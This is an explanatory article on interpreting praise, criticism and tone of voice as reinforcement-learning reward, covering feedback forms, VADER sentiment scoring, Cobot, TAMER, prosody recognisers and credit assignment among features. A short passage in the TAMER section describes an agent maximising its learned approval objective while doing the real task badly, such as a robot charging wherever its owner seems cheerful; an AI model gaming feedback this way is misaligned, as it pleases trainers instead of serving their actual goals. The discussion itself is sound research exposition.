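# Interpreting Praise, Criticism and Sentiment in Utterances as Reward Feedback

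## What does it mean to treat praise or criticism as reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from reward, a number that is higher when the program has done better. Normally an engineer writes the rule that produces this number. People who teach a robot or correct a chatbot rarely write rules, but they do say things like "great job" or "no, not like that". Speakers use these *evaluative remarks* to judge behaviour as good or bad without saying what to do instead. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to use such judgements in place of the engineer's number, or as evidence about the rule the speaker has in mind.

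A hypothetical household robot has to recharge once a day. On Monday it docks in the living room and its owner says "great job". On Tuesday it docks in the kitchen and the owner says "not there". *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar robot, and its notation fits this example well.

The robot is the *agent*. At every moment it is in some situation *s* (its position, its battery level, who else is in the room) and takes some action *a*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions it has just gone through, from leaving the hall to docking at the socket. The owner's preferences amount to a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how desirable it is. The owner has never written this function down and perhaps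 couldn't.

To make the rule learnable, Sumers and colleagues assume that it has a simple shape. They describe situations and actions by *features*, properties that are either present (1) or absent (0), such as "charging in the living room" or "a person is in the room". Each feature has a *reward weight*, the number saying how much it adds to or takes from the reward. Then

$$R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

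where φ(s,a) is the list of ones and zeros, w is the list of weights, and the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Suppose the owner's weights are +6 for charging in the living room, −4 for charging in the kitchen and −1 for charging with a person in the room. If the owner was there both times, Monday's charging is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and Tuesday's −4 − 1 = −5. For a whole trajectory, one counts how often each feature occurred and multiplies the counts by the weights.

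The robot can observe the features but doesn't know the weights. If it did, choosing where to charge would be an ordinary planning problem. Adding up the weighted features also limits which preferences the robot can represent. If an owner likes the living room except when the baby is asleep there, the reward needs a separate feature for that combination, because no pair of weights for "living room" and "baby asleep" can express an objection that applies to only one room.

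### Judging, correcting and describing

On Tuesday, the owner could instead have named a better action, as in "You should have gone to the living room," which Sumers and colleagues call *imperative* feedback. The owner could also have named a feature, as in "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen," which is *descriptive* feedback.

In an experiment on what people say when nobody restricts their feedback, 208 online participants played a game in pairs. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, without seeing the values. The teacher could see the values and afterwards typed whatever seemed useful. Each pair played ten rounds. The table shows some of the teachers' remarks, each with a *sentiment score* from −30 to 30 that gives its polarity (positive, negative or neutral) and strength.

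| Remark | Form | What the score applies to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Everything the learner just did | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | Evaluative | Everything the learner just did | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | Collecting the objects in the top-left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Descriptive | Blue squares | +13 |
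| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow objects | −16 |

The third row shows why a system should identify a message's form before calculating a reward. "Top left would have been better" gets the same +17 as "Keep it up excellent", even though the teacher is complaining. A system that treated every message as an evaluation of the last trajectory would reward the learner for going to the wrong corner.

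Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers used more description early on and moved to plain praise as learners improved, but the trend reversed when learners did badly on the sixth level. Praise was therefore most common when learners had the least left to learn. Sumers and colleagues attribute the shortage of imperatives to the game, where spelling out the best path is harder than saying which shapes are good. In a flat with two sockets, "use the other one" is easy to say, so the proportions could be quite different.

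One message can also do two of these jobs at once. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that trains AI assistants on their users' replies, gives the example "you should have checked the file first". This tells the assistant both that its response was wrong and how to change it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a household robot: "The way you handled the duster was not good", followed by the reason, which is that delicate glasses could have broken. The criticism evaluates what the robot did, and the reason identifies a feature, closeness to fragile things, that will matter again when the robot is carrying a broom.

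Sumers and colleagues handled mixtures by splitting each message at its punctuation and treating the pieces as separate utterances. This works for "Good job, but yellow is bad", but not for the remark about the file, which has no comma. The limitation probably mattered little in their game, because the three percentages add up to only 103, which suggests that few rounds contained more than one form.

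### One number, or evidence about features

According to Metz and colleagues, feedback becomes usable once someone translates it into a *target*, meaning the behaviour or features it concerns, and a *value*. Their example of a simple translator is a sentiment classifier that returns −1, 0 or +1. This gives the value, but the target must be determined another way.

In the *scalar reading*, the target of the feedback is the whole stretch of behaviour. "Great job" becomes +1 for Monday's charging, and the robot keeps nothing else from it. Wang and colleagues use this reading in one part of their system. A separate judge model receives the assistant's response and the user's next message, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward for the entire response.

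Treating praise or criticism as reward is attractive because almost any reaction can be converted to a number, even a terse "thanks, looks good" that contains no correction. Wang and colleagues also extract corrections where they can, but only some turns contain one, whereas every scored turn has a verdict. The speaker also doesn't have to explain what went wrong. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a trainer sometimes knows that an agent did well or badly without being able to say exactly why, and in those cases advice is much harder to give than a plus or a minus.

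Treating praise or criticism as reward discards everything else in the sentence. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) order training methods by how much of a verbal judgement they keep, from the whole critique to a single scalar. They accept that a scalar loses the explanation, but think the ease of collecting judgements in bulk increasingly makes up for it. That is plausible for a company with millions of conversations, but it is less help to the owner of one robot, who would like to explain something only once.

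The *feature-specific reading* treats a remark as evidence about particular reward weights. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this reading to semi-autonomous driving and robot manipulation, where a person physically corrects the machine and may speak at the same time. A language model first marks which features the utterance concerns. A second language model call proposes how far each feature's weight should shift and how confident the system should be in that shift. The weights of unmarked features barely change. When confidence is low, the physical correction counts for more.

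In one example, a driver steers away from a spot with both a puddle and a traffic cone and says "Stay away!" The model may mark both features as relevant with moderate confidence and change their weights cautiously. If the driver says "Stay away from cones" instead, the model makes a large, confident change to the cone weight alone. Both utterances are commands rather than evaluations, but criticism poses the same problem of working out what the speaker objects to. In simulation, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with baselines that used physical corrections alone or combined them with language using heuristics.

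Interpreting feedback as being about specific features lets a robot apply what it learns in new places. If it has learned that kitchens are bad, it can stay out of the kitchen in a holiday flat it has never seen. But someone has to supply the list of features, and mistakes carry over as easily as correct lessons. The living room on Monday may also have been the room with the lights off, or the room furthest from the bedroom, so the robot could attribute the feedback to the wrong feature.

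Bare praise names no feature, but it can still be read as more than a scalar reward. The robot can look up which features its own trajectory contained and treat "great job" as evidence about all of them together, which Sumers and colleagues do with a regression. If the robot was in the living room with the lights off, one remark can't show whether the person liked the room or the darkness. Tuesday's complaint about the kitchen helps if the lights were off there too, because it suggests that the praise was for the room.

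*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Evaluative feedback was a rating from 1 to 10 for a clip of up to 50 steps, while the more detailed descriptive feedback was a value for a cluster of similar situations and actions. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results, with exceptions such as a swimming task where demonstrations did better. However, a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so no description was ever vague or missing. The experiment therefore measures how useful descriptions would be if people supplied them reliably.

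The gap looks smaller with human words. Sumers and colleagues replayed their teachers' messages to artificial learners, one form at a time. The learner that had done best with live teachers reached 58.2% of the highest possible score from descriptive remarks alone, 50.4% from evaluative remarks and 31.7% from imperative ones. Praise and criticism came within eight points of explicit description, a strong result for messages that mostly mean just "good" or "bad". But the game had only nine kinds of object, so a learner with a record of what it had just collected had few candidates to choose between, far fewer than it would have in a real kitchen.

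### Cobot, and "good" as a button

One early public trial of the scalar reading took place in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world founded in 1990, where users met in the described rooms of a mansion and typed their speech and actions. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that sat in the mansion's living room as if it were another user. From May 2000, Cobot chose every few minutes among nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people sign up to a shared complaint.

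Users could type *reward* or *punish*, and Cobot received each verb as a number. The designers also counted gestures that users already made to one another, treating a *hug* as a weaker reward and a *spank* as a weaker punishment. Cobot applied all this feedback to its most recent self-initiated action. It kept separate estimates for each user and blended the preferences of whoever was present, partly so that one enthusiastic user could not dominate.

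In five months Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, about one event for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 of them gave 20 events or fewer. For most users Cobot ended up choosing almost at random. A few users, whom Isbell and colleagues call "parents", did train it. One gave 594 events, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for that user with probability 0.99. For another, who gave 69 events, it chose social commentary with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all actions were equally likely.

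Yet the average reward fell over the experiment. Isbell and colleagues attributed the drop to shifting tastes, since novelties in LambdaMOO wear off, and to satisfaction, since the two dedicated trainers gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. The researchers concluded that average reward, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, was a poor measure here.

Cobot's verbs had fixed numerical effects, so nobody had to interpret a sentence. Knox and Stone went further in 2009 with TAMER, a method in which an agent learns to predict a trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. They wrote that a trainer only needs to send a signal that can be mapped to a single number, and gave a button press and a spoken "good" or "bad" as equivalent examples. In their experiments, however, the nine people who trained agents to play Tetris and the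 nineteen who trained a simulated car to climb a hill used only two keys on a keyboard. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) keeps the same assumption and treats keyboard, mouse and verbal feedback alike as a "time-stamped numeric value" sent to the agent.

Using a key press to stand in for spoken praise or criticism is a reasonable first approximation, and it let researchers work on learning algorithms without waiting for speech recognition. But a programmer sets the reward value of a key, while it is unclear how much reward a spoken "good" should carry, or whether it should carry the same amount when the owner sighs it. Timing is also a problem. Cobot's users sometimes rewarded an automatic reply, and the credit went to its most recent self-initiated action instead. A spoken sentence takes longer than a key press and can refer to something that happened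 an hour ago, or to just one feature of it.

People also may not mean praise as a score for past actions. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people training a simulated robot also used the reward signal to guide its next actions. Treating praise as a score also leaves open whether the robot should try to collect as much of it as possible. Knox and Stone distinguish the objective an agent learns to maximise from the task its trainer wants done, and show that an agent can do well on its objective while doing the task badly. For example, a robot could learn to charge wherever its owner is in a good mood.

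Sometimes the trainer says nothing. TAMER makes no update in that case, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have quit. Cobot's best trainers went quiet when things were going well. If the robot charges in the living room again on Wednesday and the owner says nothing, a system that only counts remarks learns nothing from the silence, though the owner may be content.

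## How are words and tone of voice turned into a number?

The simplest way to turn the owner's remark into a reward is to look up its words in a list. Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues did this in 2010 with a robot that people trained by voice while it carried out its task. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) describe the system's vocabulary of 250 words, some of which had fixed rewards, such as +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". The robot received these rewards on top of the reward from the task itself.

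A fixed list is predictable because the trainer can find out in advance what each word does. But it can score "not excellent" as praise because the phrase contains "excellent", and it ignores "lovely" if nobody thought to include it. Somebody also has to choose the number for each word, and the effect of that number depends on the size of the other rewards. If reaching the goal earns 100 and each "excellent" earns more than a third of that, a trainer who says "excellent" three times along the way gives more reward than the goal does.

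### Adding grammar to the word list

Rule-based sentiment scoring keeps the word list and adds some grammatical rules. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) presents such a scorer for social media posts, and Sumers and colleagues later used it on their teachers' messages. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert paid online workers to rate over 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings for each. They kept the roughly 7,500 with a non-zero average and reasonable agreement between raters. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

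For the grammar, two experts read 800 tweets and noted what made them sound stronger or weaker. The researchers then wrote variants of 30 tweets that differed in small details and had 30 workers rate them. An exclamation mark or a word like "extremely" each made a tweet about 0.29 points more intense, and writing a sentiment word in capitals added 0.73.

*Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, gives the exact arithmetic. Suppose the owner finds the robot charging in the hallway and says "Not a very good spot!"

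| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up "good" | 1.9 |
| Add 0.293 for "very" | 2.193 |
| Multiply by −0.74 for "not" | −1.623 |
| Move 0.292 further from zero for the exclamation mark | −1.915 |
| Rescale to between −1 and 1 | −0.443 |
| Multiply by 30, as Sumers and colleagues do | −13 |

The rescaling step divides the total *s* by a number that is always larger than the size of *s*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

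This keeps a gushing message from producing a very large reward. The factor of 30 is specific to the shape-collecting game, where Sumers and colleagues tried several values and kept the best one. Without "very" and the exclamation mark, the same steps give −10, which is the score they report for "Not a good move".

VADER's rules can misjudge "very" when it follows "not". Someone who says "not very good" is often being gentler than someone who says "not good". But VADER strengthens "good" before reversing it, so the gentler remark gives the robot a lower score (−12 rather than −10, leaving out the exclamation mark).

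On 4,200 tweets, VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average of 20 human raters, almost the same as a single rater's 0.888. Hutto and Gilbert also used it to sort the tweets into positive, neutral and negative. VADER reached an F1 of 0.96 and individual raters 0.84, where F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. These are excellent results, but the task was to judge how a tweet sounds. For reward feedback, a score has to reflect whether the speaker approves of what the robot did, which can differ from how the words sound. "That was the good vase", said to a robot that has just broken it, scores +13, the same as "good" alone.

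### Wrong size, wrong sign

Breazeal and Aryananda (2002), in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, argue that it is worse for a robot in training to mistake a scolding for praise than for neutral speech.

Scoring a remark with the wrong sign distorts the average reward twice as much as missing it. Suppose every complaint about the kitchen should count as −10, and the robot averages the scores. If the scorer misses a fifth of the complaints and returns zero for them, the average is −8. If it scores the same fifth as praise, at +10, the average is −6. When a share *p* of remarks is reversed in this way, the average is (1 − 2*p*) times its correct value. If half the remarks are reversed, the average is zero and the robot learns nothing. If more than half are reversed, the average is positive and the robot learns to prefer the kitchen.

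A score with the right sign but the wrong size does less harm. The robot still avoids the kitchen, though it may misjudge how far to travel to do so.

The table shows some hard cases, scored with VADER's rules and the same factor of 30.

| Remark | Score | Probable meaning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bad" | +13 | Anything from grudging to warm approval | Size, if any |
| "Good, but next time use the other hand" | +7 | The result was fine, the choice of hand wasn't | Sign, for the hand |
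| "Great, the kitchen again" | +19 | A sarcastic complaint | Sign |
| "That was the good vase" | +13 | A complaint | Sign |

The score for "not bad" is based on a value of about −2.5 for "bad", inferred from the −16 for "I think Yellow is bad". On that basis, VADER gives "not bad" and "good" almost the same reward. Speakers would disagree about whether the two are equally positive, but "not bad" isn't a complaint.

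VADER halves the sentiment scores of words before "but" and multiplies those of words after it by 1.5. In the remark about the hand, "next time use the other hand" contains no sentiment words, so only the halved praise remains. This weak praise applies to the whole action, including the use of the hand that the owner objected to. The robot's estimate of the action is therefore roughly right, but its estimate of that one feature moves in the wrong direction.

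A scorer returns zero when it finds no sentiment in an utterance, such as "top left", which some teachers typed in the shape-collecting game. The effect of a zero depends on the learner. Knierim and colleagues' version of TAMER, for example, skips the update, while a regression treats the zero as evidence that the top left is worth nothing. Teachers generally meant that the top left was good, which is why one of Sumers and colleagues' learners counts neutral wording as positive.

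The word "no" is hard to score because it reverses praise in some remarks but not in others. VADER's list of negations includes "not", "never" and "nope" but omits "no". As a result, "great" correctly stays positive in "No, that's great", where the speaker is agreeing, but the program fails to reverse "good" in "no good". A rule that reversed any praise following "no" would fix that error but would wrongly turn "No, that's great" negative.

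Averaging over many remarks helps only if the scoring errors are random. Errors caused by sarcasm aren't random, because people are mostly sarcastic about things they dislike. If an owner says "Oh, great" every time the robot goes into the kitchen, the scorer scores it as praise each time, and more feedback makes the robot more confident that the kitchen is a good place to charge.

### Learning what remarks mean

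A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Sumers and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the reward weights of all nine kinds of object without computing a sentiment score. Its input was the teacher's message and a count of the objects the learner had just collected. They had only 388 usable rounds of play, so they created more training data by making the same colour and shape swaps in the messages and the game. For example, they changed "pink is good" to "blue is good" and adjusted the rewards to match.

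With live teachers, the network reached 35.0% of the highest possible score. A learner that used VADER and hand-written rules for finding the features, with no allowance for what teachers left unsaid, reached 34.7%. So training on real messages did no better than using a general-purpose word list. The network learned to connect praise with whatever the learner had just collected, without being programmed to do so. But it mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in the training data. It also averaged the words of each message, which discarded their order and may have made these descriptions harder to interpret.

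A designer can prompt a language model by describing the situation in ordinary language (what the robot did, what the owner said) and asking whether the owner approved. This requires no word list or labelled remarks. Wang and colleagues' judge model, which votes on an assistant's responses, works this way.

The main advantage of a language model is that it can use context. If the robot has just asked "Did I do anything wrong?", then "no" is approval, which a list of word scores can't capture. If the robot has just broken something, "That was the good vase" is a complaint. For the remark about the hand, the designer can prompt the model for a separate judgment of each feature, much as Abi Nader and colleagues do for driving, and get approval of the result along with disapproval of the hand. If the prompt asks for one overall number, the original problem returns, however good the model is.

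Sarcasm remains difficult to detect even with context, at least for small models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCrit*, tested sarcasm detection on social media posts with text and an image. Their example is the caption "what a perfect day" under a photo of a traffic jam in a downpour. This resembles the robot's problem, with the image in place of the robot's behaviour.

The test used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,409 posts, 1,037 of them sarcastic. Without special training, the model reasoned step by step and found 54% of the sarcastic posts. After training on the task, and with a second model criticising its first answer, it found 91.5%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably do better without special training. The test has only two labels, sarcastic or not, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles a remark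 that mixes praise and criticism.

The trained system detected 91.5% of the sarcastic posts in the test, but it also flagged roughly 22% of the sincere ones, which made up about 24% of all the posts it flagged. Suppose a robot's owner is sarcastic in 5 remarks out of 100, and the robot reverses the sign of every remark that the detector flags. If the error rates carried over, the robot would correct four or five sarcastic remarks and wrongly reverse about 21 sincere ones. It would correct more remarks than it wrongly reversed only if at least around one remark in five were sarcastic.

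Asking a model to reconsider its answers can make them worse. When Xu and colleagues had the trained model revise its answers without outside criticism, its F1 fell from 81.1% to 75.9%. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers removes random errors but not a misreading that the model makes every time. A robot that can talk could instead ask whether the owner was joking.

### Approval in the voice

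*Prosody* is how something is said: its pitch, loudness, energy, length and rhythm. It was practical for early social robots because they could respond to it without understanding the words.

Breazeal and Aryananda built their recogniser for Kismet, a robot head with a childlike face, large eyes and movable ears. They drew on the psychologist Anne Fernald's research on how adults speak to infants. Praise ("Good girl!") tends to have an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch, while prohibition ("Don't do that!") is low, loud and clipped. Comforting speech is quiet and falls in pitch, and calls for attention often rise. Kismet's appearance was part of the method, because people exaggerate these patterns when they feel they are addressing a small child.

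The recogniser sorts an utterance in stages:

1. It uses energy to separate soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything else.
2. Among the louder utterances, it uses average pitch and changes in energy to pick out prohibitions, which are low and uneven.
3. It separates praise from calls for attention by looking for a long rise and fall in pitch.

Breazeal and Aryananda trained their classifier on 726 recordings of two women who often worked with Kismet. It correctly classified 82% of 371 new recordings of the same women. It identified 78 of 80 prohibitions but only 64 of 84 approvals, and labelled most of the other approvals as calls for attention.

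Five other women then spoke to Kismet, each in a different language. An observer labelled their 266 utterances and rated how strongly each one conveyed its message. The recogniser correctly identified 20 of 23 strong prohibitions but only 12 of 36 medium ones, and 14 of 18 strong approvals but only 1 of 14 weak ones. It never mistook any of the 79 prohibitions for approval, or any of the 52 approvals for prohibition. An owner who speaks calmly to such a robot would often get no reaction, but would seldom get the opposite of the one intended.

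The recogniser's output changed Kismet's simulated emotions. Kismet didn't learn a task from it, though Breazeal and Aryananda hoped to use the emotions for teaching later. The emotions changed gradually, so one remark misheard as a scolding couldn't undo a run of praise. They also showed on Kismet's face, so when the robot smiled at a scolding, speakers could see the mistake and try again, often with more exaggeration. Few systems that convert remarks into reward give speakers this chance to correct them.

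In 2007, Kim and Scassellati used tone of voice as a reward for a robot called Nico. According to Knierim and colleagues, the robot's system measured three properties of the sound's energy and spectrum over snippets of 25 milliseconds. Nico used the approval or disapproval it detected to refine a waving gesture, aiming to find the one that best satisfied its tutor. It did this by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and adjusts it after every reward. Waving is an easy test because it has few variables and the tutor can judge it at a glance. It is much less clear whether tone alone could teach a longer task, such as laying a table.

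### Tone compared with words

In *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, Austermann and Yamada let each user define what approval sounds like. Their robot, a Sony AIBO dog, played simple games such as matching pictures. The program could distinguish good moves from bad ones, so it could make either on purpose and record how the user reacted. It grouped similar phrases, tones and touches, then learned which groups went with approval.

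For the last step they used a model of how animals learn to associate events:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - V_{\text{all}})$$

*V* is the strength of the link between one cue, such as a phrase or a pat on the head, and approval. *V*<sub>all</sub> is the combined strength of all the cues present, λ is the maximum (set to 1), and α and β set the speed of learning. If α times β is 0.2, a new phrase heard alone gains 0.2 the first time it appears. If the user is also patting the robot, and the pat already has a strength of 0.9, the phrase gains only 0.02, because the pat alone nearly predicted the approval. The method therefore relies most on the cues that each user uses most reliably.

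In recordings of ten Japanese users, the system told approval from disapproval correctly 83.5% of the time from words, 84.3% from tone, 88.2% from touch, and 96.0% from all three together. Tone was as informative as words here, and the higher combined accuracy shows that the channels often made different mistakes. Each remaining error gave the reward the wrong sign, because the system mistook approval for disapproval or the reverse. The figures also depend on a separate training phase for each user, in games where the robot already knew the right answer. A robot being corrected about its owner's private preferences would not have that knowledge.

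All these systems use tone to decide whether a remark is positive or negative. Knierim and colleagues asked whether tone also carries information about *how* good or bad an action was. They ran 14 sessions with 28 people, pairing a teacher with a hidden operator in each. The teacher watched a character that had to take a nut to a squirrel on a grid without hitting any of three bombs. The operator moved the character but saw only an empty grid, and had to work out the task from the teacher's voice. Teachers believed they were training a computer. They could say only "yes" and "no", and were told to speak as if to a two-year-old.

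"No" differed from "yes" in loudness for 13 of the 14 teachers and in pitch for seven. Teachers generally said "no" louder, so loudness is a fair clue to whether a remark is positive or negative, but the word itself already shows this.

The researchers measured how good each move was by its *advantage*, the difference between its expected result and that of the best move available. The best move has an advantage of zero, and worse moves have negative values. They then checked whether loudness correlated with advantage, counting the loudness of each "no" as negative. The correlation was significant for only three teachers. For two it was weak and in the expected direction (0.15 and 0.25), and for the third it was −0.25, meaning that this teacher's loudest approval went to poorer moves. There was no significant relationship across the group. Pitch correlated with advantage for one teacher,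 but the length and repetition of words did not correlate with it for any.

The result is even weaker than it looks because "no" counted as negative. A teacher who spoke in a monotone but said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones would also have produced a positive correlation.

Knierim and colleagues nevertheless tried tone as a training signal. They replayed recordings from the four sessions with complete logs to two versions of TAMER. One received only the words, while in the other, loudness, energy and pitch, adjusted for each speaker's normal voice, set the strength of the feedback. The version with tone chose significantly more of the best moves for three of the four teachers, although the average difference across the four wasn't significant. The teachers said "yes" more often than "no" and said "no" louder, so using loudness may have helped by giving the rarer criticism more weight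 rather than by conveying the value of each move. A third version in which every "no" counted for more, whatever its tone, would have tested this.

In a second study, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". A higher-pitched "yes" tended to come with larger gains in points, and a higher-pitched "no" with worse results, though the link was weak in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers added the recordings to a method that learns a reward function from ranked examples of play. During training, the program compared pairs of moments when the player said the same word. The more alike the two utterances were in pitch, the closer together it pushed the predicted rewards for those moments.

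Average scores rose from 414 to 663 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 679 to 704 in Seaquest and from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders. For each game, the researchers trained the program three times and reported the best run. They didn't train a version with the words alone, so the "yes" and "no" labels may account for some or all of the improvement.

The evidence for using tone to set the size of a reward consists of four replayed sessions and half an hour of one person's voice. This is very little data, and the speakers knew that the machine was analyzing how they spoke. The data also don't include remarks whose tone contradicts the words, such as a sighed "great", where tone might matter most.

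## Which features does "good job" give credit to?

After a robot has turned "good job" into a number, it still has to work out what the speaker was praising. This problem is called *credit assignment*, and it is hard with bare praise because the speaker doesn't specify what was good.

People who analyse customer reviews face a milder version of this problem. In *aspect-based sentiment analysis*, they identify each thing judged in a text and label the judgement as positive or negative. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories for German restaurant reviews: food, service, ambience, price and general. "It tasted really good" counts as praise for the food, although the sentence doesn't mention food. A verdict on the whole restaurant goes under "general" and isn't divided among the other categories.

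Sumers and colleagues applied this idea to reward, replacing food and service with features of the robot's situation and actions. But a robot can't just label "good job" as "general", because its next choice depends on the reward weights of individual features. It has to divide the praise among them.

### From one score to several weights

The method has five steps:

1. Compute the remark's sentiment score, written ζ (zeta).
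2. Find the target features, a list **f** with one number per feature. For an evaluative remark, these are the counts of each feature in the robot's trajectory. For a descriptive remark, they are 1 for each feature the speaker named and 0 for the rest. For an imperative remark, they are the counts for the action the speaker recommended.
3. Scale **f** so that its entries sum to 1.
4. Assume that ζ equals the weighted sum **f**·**w**, plus some random noise.
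5. Update the robot's belief about the weights **w**.

Step 2 depends on recognising the form of the remark. Sumers and colleagues trained a small classifier for this on 685 remarks from pilot games, and it reached an F1 of 0.86. They matched words to features with hand-written synonyms, such as "magenta" and "violet" for pink.

A zero in **f** means the remark doesn't concern the feature, not that the feature is worth nothing. The distinction is easy to miss, and two of the students who labelled reviews for Donhauser and colleagues marked every unmentioned category as neutral instead of leaving it blank.

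In symbols, step 4 is

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

meaning that the score follows a normal distribution centred on **f**·**w**, with variance σ². The robot's belief about the weights is also a normal distribution. It has a list of best estimates μ and a table Σ, whose diagonal holds the uncertainty (variance) of each estimate. The other entries of Σ record how errors in two estimates go together. The standard formulas for the update are

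$$k = \frac{\Sigma f}{f^\top \Sigma f + \sigma^2}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + k\,(\zeta - f^\top \mu), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - k f^\top \Sigma$$

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the actual score and the one the robot would have predicted. The list *k* divides the surprise among the features. Features that occurred often and whose weights are still uncertain get the largest shares.

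Suppose there are two features, and the robot starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25 for each. Sumers and colleagues chose this variance because it puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of object values in their game. They set the noise variance to 0.5. The robot collects three pink squares and one blue circle, so **f** = (0.75, 0.25), and the teacher says "good job". VADER would score this at about +13, but this example uses +15 to keep the arithmetic simple.

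The denominator of *k* is 25 × (0.75² + 0.25²) + 0.5 = 16.125. This gives *k* = (18.75, 6.25) / 16.125, or about (1.16, 0.39). Multiplying by the surprise of 15 gives the first set of weights in the table.

| | Pink square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After "good job" (+15) | 17.4 | 5.8 |
| After "Blue circles are bad" (−16) | 24.3 | −15.5 |

The second remark names only the blue circle, so **f** = (0, 1), yet it also raises the pink square's weight by almost 7, because "good job" gave the two weights a negative covariance in Σ. The robot has recorded that the mixture was good, so if the blue circle turns out to be bad, the pink squares must have been good enough to make up for it.

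That inference is sound if the teacher considered everything the robot collected. If the teacher never noticed the blue circle, there was nothing to make up for, and 24.3 is too high.

### How large is a "good job"?

The factor of 30 that turns VADER's output into ζ has no natural justification, but it affects how much the learner in the shape-collecting game explores. Before each level, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its belief and follows the best plan for those weights. Doubling every score doubles every estimated weight, which moves the estimates further apart. The formula for Σ doesn't contain ζ, so the uncertainty around the estimates stays the same and the learner experiments less. A robot that always acted on its best estimates would make the same choices with or without the doubling.

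The method in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a language model directly on pairs of answers and verbal reactions, so it doesn't require choosing a scale.

The noise variance of 0.5 is also questionable. It means that a teacher's score typically falls within about 0.7 points of the "correct" value, on a scale from −30 to 30. People are much less consistent than that. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that people watching an agent play gave very different feedback to nearly identical behaviour. With a noise variance of 25, the same "good job" would move the weights only to 6.9 and 2.3. Sumers and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked best in their game, where a learner had only ten rounds and benefited from drawing conclusions quickly.

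Contradictory remarks don't increase this robot's uncertainty, again because Σ doesn't depend on ζ. If one run earns +17 and an identical run earns −10, the robot estimates a value in between, with the same uncertainty as if the teacher had given that value twice.

### Credit for being present

After "good job", the blue circle has a weight of 5.8 only because it was present. The score determines one quantity, 0.75 times the pink weight plus 0.25 times the blue weight, which is about 15. Pink and blue weights of 20 and 0 satisfy this, as do 25 and −15, or 0 and 60. The regression returns roughly the pair closest to zero, where the robot's estimates started, so each feature gets credit in proportion to how often it occurred.

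Repeating the praise doesn't help. Ten "good jobs" for the same mixture give weights of 17.9 and 6.0, still three to one.

Varied behaviour helps show which feature deserves the credit. Suppose the robot next collects one pink square and three blue circles, and hears "not a good move" (−10). The weight for pink becomes 25.6 and the weight for blue −20.7, even though the teacher never named a colour.

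This only works if the praise varies with the quality of the run. Suppose the robot instead collects only pink squares on its second run and receives another "good job", scored at +15. The weight of the blue circle then rises to 10.6, while that of the pink square falls to 15.3. This is because an all-pink run should have earned warmer praise than the mixed one if blue circles were much worse than pink squares. But the teacher may say "good job" whenever things go well.

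Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured what happens when a reward function credits the wrong one of two features. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training for the picking task, the larger cube was always red. The learner received comparisons between pairs of runs instead of single remarks, but the ambiguity is the same because the cube handled in the preferred run was always both larger and red.

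On new pairs with the same colours, the learned reward function ranked the better run higher 98% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. With camera images as input, it fell to 17%, so the function usually favoured the small red cube.

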